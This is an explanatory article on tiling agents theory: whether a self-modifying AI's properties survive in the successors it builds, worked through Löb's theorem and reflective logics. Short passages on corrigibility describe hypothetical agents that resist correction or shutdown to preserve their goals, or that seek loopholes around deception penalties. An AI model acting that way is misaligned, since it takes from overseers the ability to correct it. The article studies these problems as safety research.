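# Tiling Agents and Vingean Reflection: Which Properties of an Agent Survive in the Successors It Builds

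## What does it mean for an agent to trust a successor?

Tiling agents theory is a small branch of mathematical research on AI safety. It studies which of an agent's properties last when the agent builds other agents or rewrites its own code. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve some aim, usually a hypothetical AI system, though the definitions also cover people. A successor is any agent that another agent builds, including a modified version of the builder. Researchers say that a set of properties tiles, as a single shape can tile a floor, when agents with those properties approve successors that share them, generation after generation.

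Suppose engineers give an AI system a safeguard against doing serious harm, and the system can edit its own code. The safeguard is of little use in the long run if the system has a motive to remove it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this worry and adds that a system might also get rid of a safeguard by manipulating people. A successor is normally more capable than its builder, since otherwise there is little reason to build it. This makes the problem mathematically awkward, because the builder has to approve a successor whose behaviour it cannot work out in advance.

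### Self-modification as building

A program that edits a line of its own code can be counted as having built a new agent, because a real machine is part of the world it acts on. Older formal models put the agent outside its environment. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which assumes that its future versions will keep maximising expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) object that outside forces may interfere with a real machine's workings. The machine may also try to spread itself over many computers, so that no single thing is "the agent" any more.

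They therefore adapt a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that treats a future version of the agent as part of the environment, and the agent has to convince itself that this part will behave well. In their version, each action determines both what the agent does externally, such as moving a robot's arm, and its next internal state, so every action leaves a successor. If the agent keeps its code unchanged, the successor is a copy, and the agent must justify that choice like any other. An agent that cannot justify even an exact copy of itself has a problem before it considers any improvements.

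### Why a builder cannot check a smarter successor's moves

The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the predicted move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they must have given up the ability to predict its moves when they built it, as Arbital's online AI alignment entry *Vingean uncertainty* points out. They still knew that the program chose its moves by searching the tree of possible continuations for ones that led towards a win. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, says this gave them a "well-justified but abstract belief" that the program was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end.

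One might suspect that such a belief is only a vague forecast of the moves. It isn't, and Arbital has a neat argument to show why. Let an onlooker assign a probability to each legal move, say 5 per cent to each of twenty. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that draws its moves at random from exactly those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet the forecast of the result is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move that the onlooker thought unlikely, it has probably found something good, and a human opponent should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. The onlooker's confidence in Deep Blue rests on a fact about how it selects moves, and no list of move probabilities contains that fact. (An onlooker with unlimited computing power could follow every line to the end, and the gap between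 the two forecasts would close.)

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, apply the point to agents that build agents. A parent cannot check what a smarter successor would do in every scenario, because if it could, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter. Textbook methods such as backward induction, which works back from the last move of a game to the first, assume that the parent can make this check.

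The argument only rules out predicting everything a smarter agent will do, not predicting some of it. Any club player can tell that Deep Blue will take a checkmate in one. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, where the best play is common knowledge, greater intelligence doesn't make an agent unpredictable.

### Three principles

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff brought these considerations together in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Three principles from that paper recur throughout later work.

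Deep Blue illustrates the Vingean principle that a builder cannot predict the exact actions of a successor smarter than itself, so it must base its trust on general facts about the successor. In the formal work, this becomes a syntactic rule that the builder may mention the successor's actions only inside a quantifier, as in "for every action the successor might take, if it takes that action, then the goal will be met". The builder may not name a particular action and reason from it. Vingean reflection is reliable reasoning about a smarter successor that follows this rule.

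The tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve a successor that uses the same criterion of action, which is the condition an agent must establish before it acts. Such approval should remain possible beyond the first few generations of successors. There is something incoherent about an agent that considers its own way of deciding good enough to act on but is unwilling to build a successor that decides the same way.

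Under the naturalistic principle, an agent reasons about itself and its successors with the same tools that it uses on the rest of the world. Fallenstein and Soares build this into their model by treating self-modification as an action like any other. The principle seems to matter because it rules out a shortcut for getting agents to tile. A programmer could write in a special rule, "always approve copies of yourself", and the agent would then approve copies forever without having any reason to think they were good.

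### Trust, relative to what?

The 2013 term "approving" a successor suits an agent that needs a positive argument before it builds anything. Demski and colleagues use a more general notion of trust. They distinguish the agent over time from the agent-moment, which is the agent at the point where it makes a single decision. One agent-moment (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) if, given the opportunity to modify the trustee, it does not prefer to do so. A set of properties tiles across an agent's life if the agent's earlier moments trust its later ones in this sense.

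Trust of this kind is always relative to a stated set of possible modifications. If the only modification available is a faster processor, declining it doesn't show whether an agent would leave its successor's goals alone. A tiling claim is meaningful only if the set includes modifications that would destroy the property in question, and Demski and colleagues require this in their definition.

The definition seems to support two further inferences. First, indifference counts as trust, so a theorem can establish trust without showing that the trustor sees any merit in the trustee. Second, trust does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent with harmful aims will trust a successor that shares them, so bad properties can tile as well as good ones.

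A property also rarely tiles by itself. Any argument that a safeguard will last depends on other facts about the agent, such as how it forms beliefs or compares actions, and if the agent is willing to change those, the argument no longer holds. For this reason, Demski and colleagues usually ask whether a whole abstract design tiles. Demski had described tiling slightly differently in *Seeking collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with the project, where a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it.

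The definition does not require the trustor and trustee to be the same agent, so it has four applications. The first is from AI to AI, where the question is whether an AI system will keep its safety properties as it changes. The second is from agent to agent in general, where tiling is a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent with itself. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, fails this test on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The third is from human to AI, a version of the alignment problem where the question is whether people who built AI systems to a given proposal would later have reason to wish they had built them differently. Demski and colleagues think this application may matter even more than the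 first, because it bears on which properties are worth preserving at all. The fourth is from AI to human, where the question is whether an AI system is content to let people make their own choices, including the choice to shut it down.

They are frank that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they offer much practical advice on any of the four.

### Goals, and ways of pursuing them

Most of the formal results concern object-level goals, which are outcomes in the world that an agent tries to bring about, such as somebody pressing a certain button or a building staying above freezing. Meta-level properties describe how the agent makes decisions or responds to correction. Much of what people want from a safe AI system is meta-level.

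Corrigibility means accepting shutdown and correction by authorised people without resisting or manipulating them. A corrigible warehouse robot stops when its operator presses the stop button, and does nothing beforehand to make the press more or less likely. The second requirement is the difficult one. Soares and Fallenstein described a toy version called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses the button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. They doubted that penalties for deception would help with corrigibility in general, since an agent under such penalties would still have an incentive to resist modification and would look for ways around the technical definition of "deception".

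Myopia is a limit on how far ahead an agent looks. A myopic scheduling program picks the best timetable for today and ignores how that choice affects tomorrow.

Limited optimisation is the broader idea of deliberately restricting how hard or how far ahead an agent optimises. A route planner is limited in this sense if it accepts the first route under thirty minutes when it has time to find the fastest, but not if it stops only because it lacks the memory to finish the search.

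Soares and Fallenstein argue that, by default, agents have incentives to preserve their own preferences, even where those conflict with what their programmers intended. These incentives may not extend to properties other than goals. An agent that wants a building kept warm has an obvious reason to build successors that want the same, but no equally obvious reason to build successors that accept shutdown or stop searching early, because two successors may differ in both respects and still keep the building equally warm. The incentive that helps a goal tile also works against correcting the goal if it turns out to be wrong.

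### From a rejection letter to formal logic

The Vingean principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected an attempt with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky presented the self-modification problem in a 2011 talk on open problems in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held workshops on logic, probability and reflection in 2012 and 2013. MIRI (2013) reported that work at the first workshop had led to a set theory strong enough to formalise ordinary mathematical reasoning. It hoped that a similar approach might get round Löb's theorem, the result in logic that obstructs self-trust. Eight more participants, including Benja Fallenstein, joined the opening part of the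 second workshop in April 2013. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper came out the same year, and in 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares surveyed the field in a report on Vingean reflection.

The abstract of that survey, which appears in MIRI's *New report*, also explains why most of the early work is about agents that act on proofs. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect the Vingean principle. In its standard form it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such an agent, once it knew its successor's code, would know everything the successor would do in any given situation, and the problem would vanish by assumption. Proofs behave differently. A reasoner can prove a general statement about a program without running the program on every input, much as engineers do when they verify autopilot software. Fallenstein and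 Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, and offered the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. (The theorems of 2025 return to expected utility, by way of a decision theory that drops some of the usual assumptions.)

Understanding the results requires only a little logic. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds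 of the next one.

Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers. PA can then express "the theory T has a proof of the sentence φ" as a claim about numbers. Logicians write this claim as □φ, adding the name of the theory when it might be unclear. This coding lets a builder that reasons in PA consider a successor that also acts on proofs.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if whatever it proves is true, which asks for more. If one adds to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the resulting theory is consistent, assuming that PA is, and yet it proves something false. The soundness schema for T is the collection of claims

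□φ → φ

with one claim for each sentence φ: if T proves φ, then φ. It has to be a collection because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and so the language has no single sentence that means "everything T proves is true".

Suppose a builder knows that its successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The builder then knows that T proves the safety of any action the successor takes. To conclude that the action *is* safe, the builder needs the schema, which lets it infer φ from □φ.

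That step assumes more than it appears to. Substituting 0 = 1 for φ in the schema gives "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, it follows that T does not prove that 0 = 1, so T is consistent. Any theory that proves its own soundness schema therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory can do that if it contains PA and a computer can list its axioms.

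## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not trust a successor that reasons as it does?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper starts from a deliberately simple model of one agent deciding whether to build another. Yudkowsky called it the most straightforward way to set up the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post announcing a draft of the paper. The model fails at a single step of the builder's reasoning.

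### A builder, a successor and two registers

The builder is A1, the successor is A0, and both want to achieve a goal G. Each successor's number is one lower than its builder's, and the last agent in any chain is A0. Both agents reason in the same theory T, which contains PA and enough axioms about the world to describe the agents and the effects of their actions.

A0 performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T that G comes about if it performs b. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, and the result is the null outcome ∅, a harmless default.

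Suppose A0 can write a number into each of two memory registers. It earns $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, gets $0 if it leaves the registers alone, and loses $1000 if it writes any other pair. G is the $20. T easily proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so A0 can write 2 and 6. Writing 3 and 5 would lose $1000, because they have the right sum but their product is 15. It makes sense to wait for a proof here, because an agent that guessed would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time to break even.

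Now suppose A1 has not solved the equations and would like to build A0 to do it. A1 can't demand a guarantee of G, since for all it knows A0 will never find a proof and will do nothing. It therefore accepts either result. A1's criterion of action is that it must prove

A1 builds A0 → (∅ ∨ G)

where ∨ means "or". In the example, A1 must prove that building A0 ends with $20 or $0 and never with a loss of $1000. (One could loosen A0's own criterion in the same way, so that both agents accept "∅ or G", and the argument below would not change.)

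A1 could of course solve this particular pair of equations, but then it would have no use for A0. To respect the Vingean principle, it refers to A0's action only through the variable b, as "whatever action A0 takes". Its reasoning goes like this:

1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 will perform an action b only if T proves "if A0 performs b, then G". A1 learns this from A0's design, for instance by confirming that the output hardware stays locked until a proof checker accepts a proof.
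2. If A0 performs no action, the result is ∅. This is also a fact about the design.
3. Suppose A1 builds A0. Then either A0 performs no action, and the result is ∅, or it performs some action b.
4. If it performs b, then by line 1, T proves "if A0 performs b, then G".
5. Therefore, if A0 performs b, then G.
6. A0 does perform b, so G.
7. In either case, the result is ∅ or G.

Between lines 4 and 5 the words "T proves" disappear. Everything else is engineering or elementary logic, but this step needs the soundness schema. If φ(b) stands for "if A0 performs b, then G", A1 needs

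□φ(b) → φ(b), for every b.

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its soundness schema for all sentences, because it cannot prove the instance for 0 = 1. A1 doesn't need that instance. It needs only the instances about A0's actions and the goal, but by Löb's theorem T cannot prove all of those either.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle. Gödel had shown that a sentence asserting its own unprovability has no proof, provided the theory is consistent. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence asserting that it *is* provable. As the Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* explains, Gödel's argument doesn't settle the matter, because supposing that Henkin's sentence has a proof leads to no contradiction. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it does have one. He had first applied his method only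 to Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general form:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves every statement of the form "if ψ, then φ". So T can prove its own soundness for exactly those sentences that it can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that this is surprising, because everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, yet PA can prove its own soundness for a given sentence only if it proves that sentence.

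The proof adapts an old trick for proving that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then what it asserts holds, so if X is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that X is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that *if* X is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what X asserts. So X is true, and Santa Claus exists. In everyday language this is a paradox. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument into sound mathematics, because arithmetic can define its own provability but not its own truth.

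The proof needs a sentence that plays the part of X. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence λ for which T proves λ ↔ (□λ → φ). In words, λ is equivalent to "if λ is provable, then φ". The proof also needs three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves a sentence, T also proves that it proves it. A proof is a finite object, and T can check it.
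- **D2.** T proves □(α → β) → (□α → □β). Given a proof of "if α then β" and a proof of α, one can join them to get a proof of β, and T can verify this.
- **D3.** T proves □α → □□α. This is D1 again, except that T now establishes it as a general fact about its own proofs.

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. λ ↔ (□λ → φ). The diagonal lemma provides this.
2. λ → (□λ → φ). This is one half of line 1.
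3. □(λ → (□λ → φ)). T proved line 2, so by D1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □λ → □(□λ → φ). D2 moves the box inside the implication.
5. □λ → (□□λ → □φ). D2 again, applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □λ → □□λ. This is D3.
7. □λ → □φ. Given □λ, line 6 supplies the □□λ that line 5 asks for. So if λ is provable, φ is provable.
8. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
9. □λ → φ. Lines 7 and 8 together.
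10. λ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
11. □λ. T has just proved λ, so D1 applies.
12. φ. Lines 9 and 11 together.

The first seven lines hold for any φ, and the assumption of soundness enters only at line 8. Four more lines then prove φ in T, and the only support for φ is the assumption that φ is true if T proves it. *Loebs_Theorem*, a file in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a version of the proof for Isabelle, a program that checks every inference.

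One possible repair is to use a logic that avoids Löb's theorem by giving up one of the conditions its proof needs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three: the ability to express sentences like λ, a logic that obeys the usual modal rules (which correspond to D1 and D2), and the principle behind D3.

### Where the builder gets stuck

Both agents use T, so the theorem applies directly to A1's step from line 4 to line 5. T proves □φ(b) → φ(b) for a given action b only if it already proves φ(b). To get this implication for every action open to A0, A1 would have to prove beforehand that each action either leads to the goal or is one A0 will never take. A1 wanted to build A0 because it had not settled those questions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system cannot trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

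In the register example, A1 can easily prove that writing 3 and 5 would lose $1000. It also knows that A0 will write 3 and 5 only if T proves that doing so earns $20. To conclude that A0 won't write them, A1 needs to show that T has no such proof. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent, which T cannot do. Unless A1 traces A0's computation step by step to see what it writes, A1 can't rule out that A0 will write a pair that A1 knows to be wrong.

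The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent agent that acts on proofs cannot, in general, trust a successor that uses the same proof system. For example, A1 would act on any proof in T that it found itself, but it cannot prove that an exact copy doing the same will behave well.

The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts on proofs from accepting the successor it has most reason to accept, one that reasons as it does. This is easy to confuse with a milder problem. Some safe changes to a program have no proof of safety, so an agent that insists on proof will reject some good successors. A designer could tolerate those rejections, and work on the Löbian obstacle does not try to prevent them.

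The programmers also can't add the missing claims as axioms. They can add the soundness schema for T to T, but the result is a new theory, and an agent that uses the new theory needs the schema for *that* one. If they use a self-referential definition to produce a theory that contains its own soundness schema, then Löb's theorem applies to every sentence and the theory proves all of them. It proves that writing 3 and 5 earns $20, so an agent using it could act on that valid proof and lose the $1000.

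None of this causes trouble when A1 can see the proof. Suppose A0 submits its proof about 2 and 6 to A1 before it writes anything. Once A1 has checked each step, it has itself proved the conclusion in T, without needing to know whether T's proofs are reliable in general.

The same contrast appears inside the logic. For any sentence φ and any particular number p, T proves the claim "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ by that same proof. If p does not, T proves that it does not by a routine calculation, and the claim holds because its "if" part is false. A1 needs the single statement that covers all p at once, since it doesn't know which proof A0 will find. But T may prove every individual case without proving the general statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the claim that a number does not code a proof of a contradiction.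 PA proves this for each individual number, but it doesn't prove the general statement, which is the consistency of PA.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives an intuition for why the step from "provable" to "true" can be unsafe even in a sound theory. The formula □φ means "there is a number that codes a proof of φ". The axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in structures that contain extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, □φ might hold only because a nonstandard number codes a "proof" with infinitely many steps, which gives no assurance that φ is true. T's axioms cannot exclude these structures, so the step from □φ to φ is not safe inside T.

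Nik Weaver makes a related distinction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). It is easier for an agent to endorse a second agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible than to affirm in advance every such judgement the second agent might make. Weaver suggests that the harder problem reduces to the easier one if the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. However, the successor then no longer acts on its own authority, which is usually the reason for building a successor.

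Computer scientists still consider requiring proofs from self-modifying programs. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that each modification a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that engineers can establish properties of the system even though it changes while it runs. Proving a particular change correct doesn't raise the obstacle. It seems to arise only if a change also replaces the part of the system that approves later changes, and the system must prove in its own logic that whatever the replacement accepts will be right. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite all of itself, including its proof system, does face this obstacle, according to a MIRI paper quoted in a comment on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*.

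### Weaker and weaker successors

A builder can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T0 be the theory T from before, let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. If T0 is sound, the soundness claims added to make T1 are true, so T1 is also sound. The same argument applies to each later theory.

An agent that reasons in T1 can go through A1's seven lines about a successor that reasons in T0. Line 5 requires the soundness of T0, which T1 includes as an axiom schema. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the schema covers only proofs in T0.

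However, each generation loses a level. An agent with T5 can build one with T4, which can build one with T3, and so on until the fifth successor has T0. That agent has no soundness schema for any theory on the list, so it cannot approve a successor this way. No agent in the chain can approve an exact copy of itself either.

An agent that starts from an infinite level can still build only a finite chain of successors. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite "ordinals". After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The theory Tω contains the axioms of every Tn for finite n. An agent with Tω can prove that each Tn is sound, so it can build a successor that uses any of them, such as T1,000,000. But it has to choose one, and once it does, the chain has a fixed maximum length. An agent that starts at ω + 3 can pass through ω + 2, ω + 1 and ω before it has to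 choose a finite level. Starting from a larger ordinal doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The later agents are also less capable, because their weaker theories cannot prove some facts that a plan may depend on. A standard example concerns Goodstein sequences, which start from a whole number and follow a simple arithmetical rule. Many grow to enormous values, but all of them eventually reach zero. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, but it cannot prove the general claim that every sequence reaches zero. Adding the soundness schema for PA makes the general proof possible, because PA can prove that it has a proof for each starting number, and the schema turns this into the claim about all of them. (This requires the form of the schema that A1 used, in which φ may contain a variable.) An agent with the stronger theory could therefore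 act on a plan that depends on the general claim, while its successor, reasoning in PA, could not justify the same plan.

Starting the chain at level 10<sup>100</sup> seems a fair stopgap, since it would outlast any machine and few practical plans seem to depend on Goodstein sequences. It still doesn't satisfy the tiling principle, under which an agent should be able to approve successors that decide as it does. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, where every action leaves a successor, an agent of this kind would apparently lose a level each time it acted, even if it never edited its code and however well its successors pursued G.

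### An endless sequence that fails

Chains of this kind end because the list of theories has a bottom, so an obvious repair is to use a list without one. Let S0, S1, S2 and so on be an infinite sequence of theories in which each Sn consists of PA plus the soundness schema for the next theory, Sn+1. The diagonal lemma makes this definition legitimate, even though each theory refers to one not yet defined. The first agent uses S0 and builds a successor that uses S1, which builds one that uses S2, and so on without end. Each agent has the soundness schema it needs for its successor, and none has to assume the soundness of its own theory.

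Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Informally, the sequence that begins at S1 has the same structure as the one that begins at S0, so trusting S1 is too close to trusting S0. A short argument, again using Löb's theorem, makes this precise. Let ι be the sentence "for every n, Sn is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves ι.
2. Each Sn contains PA, so each Sn also proves ι. In particular, Sn proves that Sn+1 is inconsistent.
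3. Each Sn contains the soundness schema for Sn+1, so it also proves that Sn+1 is consistent.
4. So each Sn proves a contradiction, whatever n is. That is what ι asserts.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if PA proves ι, then ι. The reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves □ι → ι, where □ stands for provability in PA.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ι.

The supposition in step 1 is true, so steps 2 to 4 hold unconditionally. The contradiction already appears in S0, the first agent's theory, because its soundness axioms imply that S1 is consistent while its PA axioms prove that S1 is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in S0 can therefore prove that any action achieves its goal. In the register example, it would have a proof in favour of every pair of numbers.

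The argument depends on step 5, where PA proves for all n at once that each theory in the sequence contains the soundness schema for the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first working repair keeps the endless sequence and attaches to the soundness axioms a condition that PA can prove for each n separately but not for all n at once.

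## Which changes to the logic restore trust, and at what cost?

Marcello Herreshoff found a condition of this kind in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics. Let ψ(n) be the claim that the number n does not code a ZF proof of a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, PA can prove ψ(n) for each number separately. But neither PA nor the stronger ZF can prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that statement amounts to the consistency of ZF.

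### A chain of theories with no bottom

Herreshoff's theories H0, H1, H2 and so on each consist of PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (Hn+1 proves φ → φ).

This definition refers ahead, as that of the S-theories did. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

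An agent that reasons in H0 checks that the number 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF. This removes the condition and gives the agent the full soundness schema for H1, so it can approve a successor that reasons in H1, and the chain never has to stop. The argument that made the S-theories inconsistent no longer works, because PA would have to prove for all n at once that each theory trusts the next, which it cannot do.

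That removes one proof of inconsistency, but there might be others. The proof that the H-theories are consistent, provided ZF is, runs as follows.

1. Work inside ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Some number codes a proof of a contradiction. Let n be the smallest.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Hn have no effect, and Hn proves only what PA proves.
3. For smaller numbers the condition holds. So Hn−1 is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, Hn−2 adds the schema for *that* theory, and so on up to H0. This is a finite chain of ever-weaker theories, and ZF can prove that every theory in it is consistent.
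4. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, H0 is consistent". Turned round, this says that if H0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
5. Now step outside ZF, and suppose that H0 really is inconsistent. ZF could check the offending proof, and by line 4 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, H0 is too. The consistency of the other theories follows one at a time. H0 proves that H1 is consistent, and if H1 were inconsistent, H0 would also prove that it is inconsistent, which would make H0 itself inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a construction by the logician Albert Visser that uses the same trick with ZF.

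The drawback is that each of these theories proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let χ be the sentence "ZF is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves that every Hn proves χ. Then Hn proves that Hn+1 proves χ. If ψ(n) holds, the soundness schema gives χ. If ψ(n) fails, then n codes a contradiction in ZF, so χ holds. Hn therefore proves χ in either case. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem the conclusion holds without the supposition.

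A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false claim of the form "this never happens", because PA could check any actual counterexample. But it can prove a false claim that something eventually happens. An agent that reasons in H0 and wants a button pressed could, it seems, start a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and presses the button when it finds one. Because of its false belief, the agent would have a proof that the program will press the button, but the program never would.

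### Trusting successors about "never"

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, removes the false belief by weakening each theory. Each theory is PA plus one axiom, "if ψ(n), then the next theory is consistent", where ψ(n) is a statement about ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). These theories are sound because the next theory is in fact consistent, so the added axiom is true.

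Consistency is a weaker assumption than the soundness schema, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the next theory proves that a certain disaster never happens. If the disaster did happen at some time, PA could verify this by computation, so the next theory would also prove that it happened and would be inconsistent. A builder that knows the next theory is consistent can therefore trust its proofs that such disasters never happen. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", as long as a computer could in principle check whether the world survives up to any given time. The guarantee does not cover a goal such as "press the button at some point".

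Agents in this chain also lose very little. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, which the next cannot prove about itself. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on every theory in the chain has the same ordinal.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the result to agents that care about total reward over time. In their model, an agent has a fixed default action, and an untrusted component may suggest a replacement if it supplies a proof that the replacement is at least as good. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the weights on later steps shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Rewards after any given step can therefore change the total by at most a known amount. This means the agent can restate "this action is at least as good as the default" as "no calculation up to a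 finite step ever refutes this", which is a claim that something never happens. If a computer can work out the rewards and weights, the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

The technique did not carry over to the Gödel machine, which changes itself only if it can prove that changing is better than staying the same. The machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case it might accept a faulty proof for a policy that happens to be the best possible. So it can't prove that any change is strictly better.

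No condition used in place of ψ can give a machine-generated chain the full soundness schema without false beliefs. Łełyk and Walsh start from an earlier theorem by Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov about 2-consistency, which amounts to soundness for claims such as "from some time on, the heating never fails". No computer can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A theory that has the full schema for the next one proves that the next one is 2-consistent. So in any endless chain of this kind that a machine could generate, every theory proves something false.

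The barrier disappears one level down, for theories that are sound for claims that something eventually happens. There are endless sequences of such theories in which each proves that the next is sound in the same sense. The new work in 2025 concerns sequences that no computer can list, and whether the barrier holds for them depends on how the sequence is written in arithmetic. Such sequences are unlikely to help a builder, because it presumably has to compute which theory its successor will use.

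### An unknown number of safe steps

In all these chains, the successor uses a different theory from its builder. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also describes, lets both use the same theory. Programmers use the term for code that works on any type of data. Here, the theory works for any value of an unknown number.

Add to PA a symbol κ that stands for some natural number, without saying which. Call the new theory K. For every formula φ it has the axiom

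κ > 0 → (K proves φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

In words, if κ is not zero and K proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. (The formula may contain other variables as well.)

We can show that K is sound by induction on the value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is false, so everything K proves is true. Now suppose that everything K proves is true when κ stands for some number k, and let κ stand for k + 1. The new axioms then mean that everything K proves is true when κ is read as k, which is what we supposed. The axioms are therefore true, and so is everything K proves. It follows that K's theorems are true for every value of κ, and a theorem that doesn't mention κ is simply true.

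Löb's theorem causes no problem because K does not prove the soundness schema. Substituting 0 = 1 for φ turns the axiom into "if κ > 0, then K is consistent". K proves this conditional but cannot prove that κ > 0.

Consider an agent that takes an action at time t only if K proves that the world will then stay safe for κ steps, counting from t. It wants to leave behind a successor that uses K and applies the same criterion at time t + 1. It can reason like this:

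1. If κ is 0, "safe for κ steps" asks for nothing, so it holds.
2. Suppose κ > 0. If the successor does nothing, the result is harmless. Otherwise it performs some action b, and K proves "if b, then safe for κ steps from t + 1".
3. By the axiom, if b, then safe for κ − 1 steps from t + 1.
4. The successor performs b, so the world is safe for κ − 1 steps from t + 1.
5. The builder has checked that its own step at time t is harmless. Adding that step gives κ safe steps from t.

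Each act of trust uses up one of the κ steps, just as it used up a level with ever-weaker theories, but here the builder's own step makes up for it. The successor can repeat the argument about its own successor, and so on for any number of generations.

A person who follows the induction can see that κ might be any number, so an agent that guarantees κ safe steps in fact guarantees any number of them. The agent can't draw this conclusion. It can't even prove that κ is more than zero, so it can't rule out that it is guaranteeing no safe steps at all. Only its designers know why its criterion is a good one, which is uncomfortably close to the special rule "always approve copies of yourself" that the naturalistic principle was supposed to exclude.

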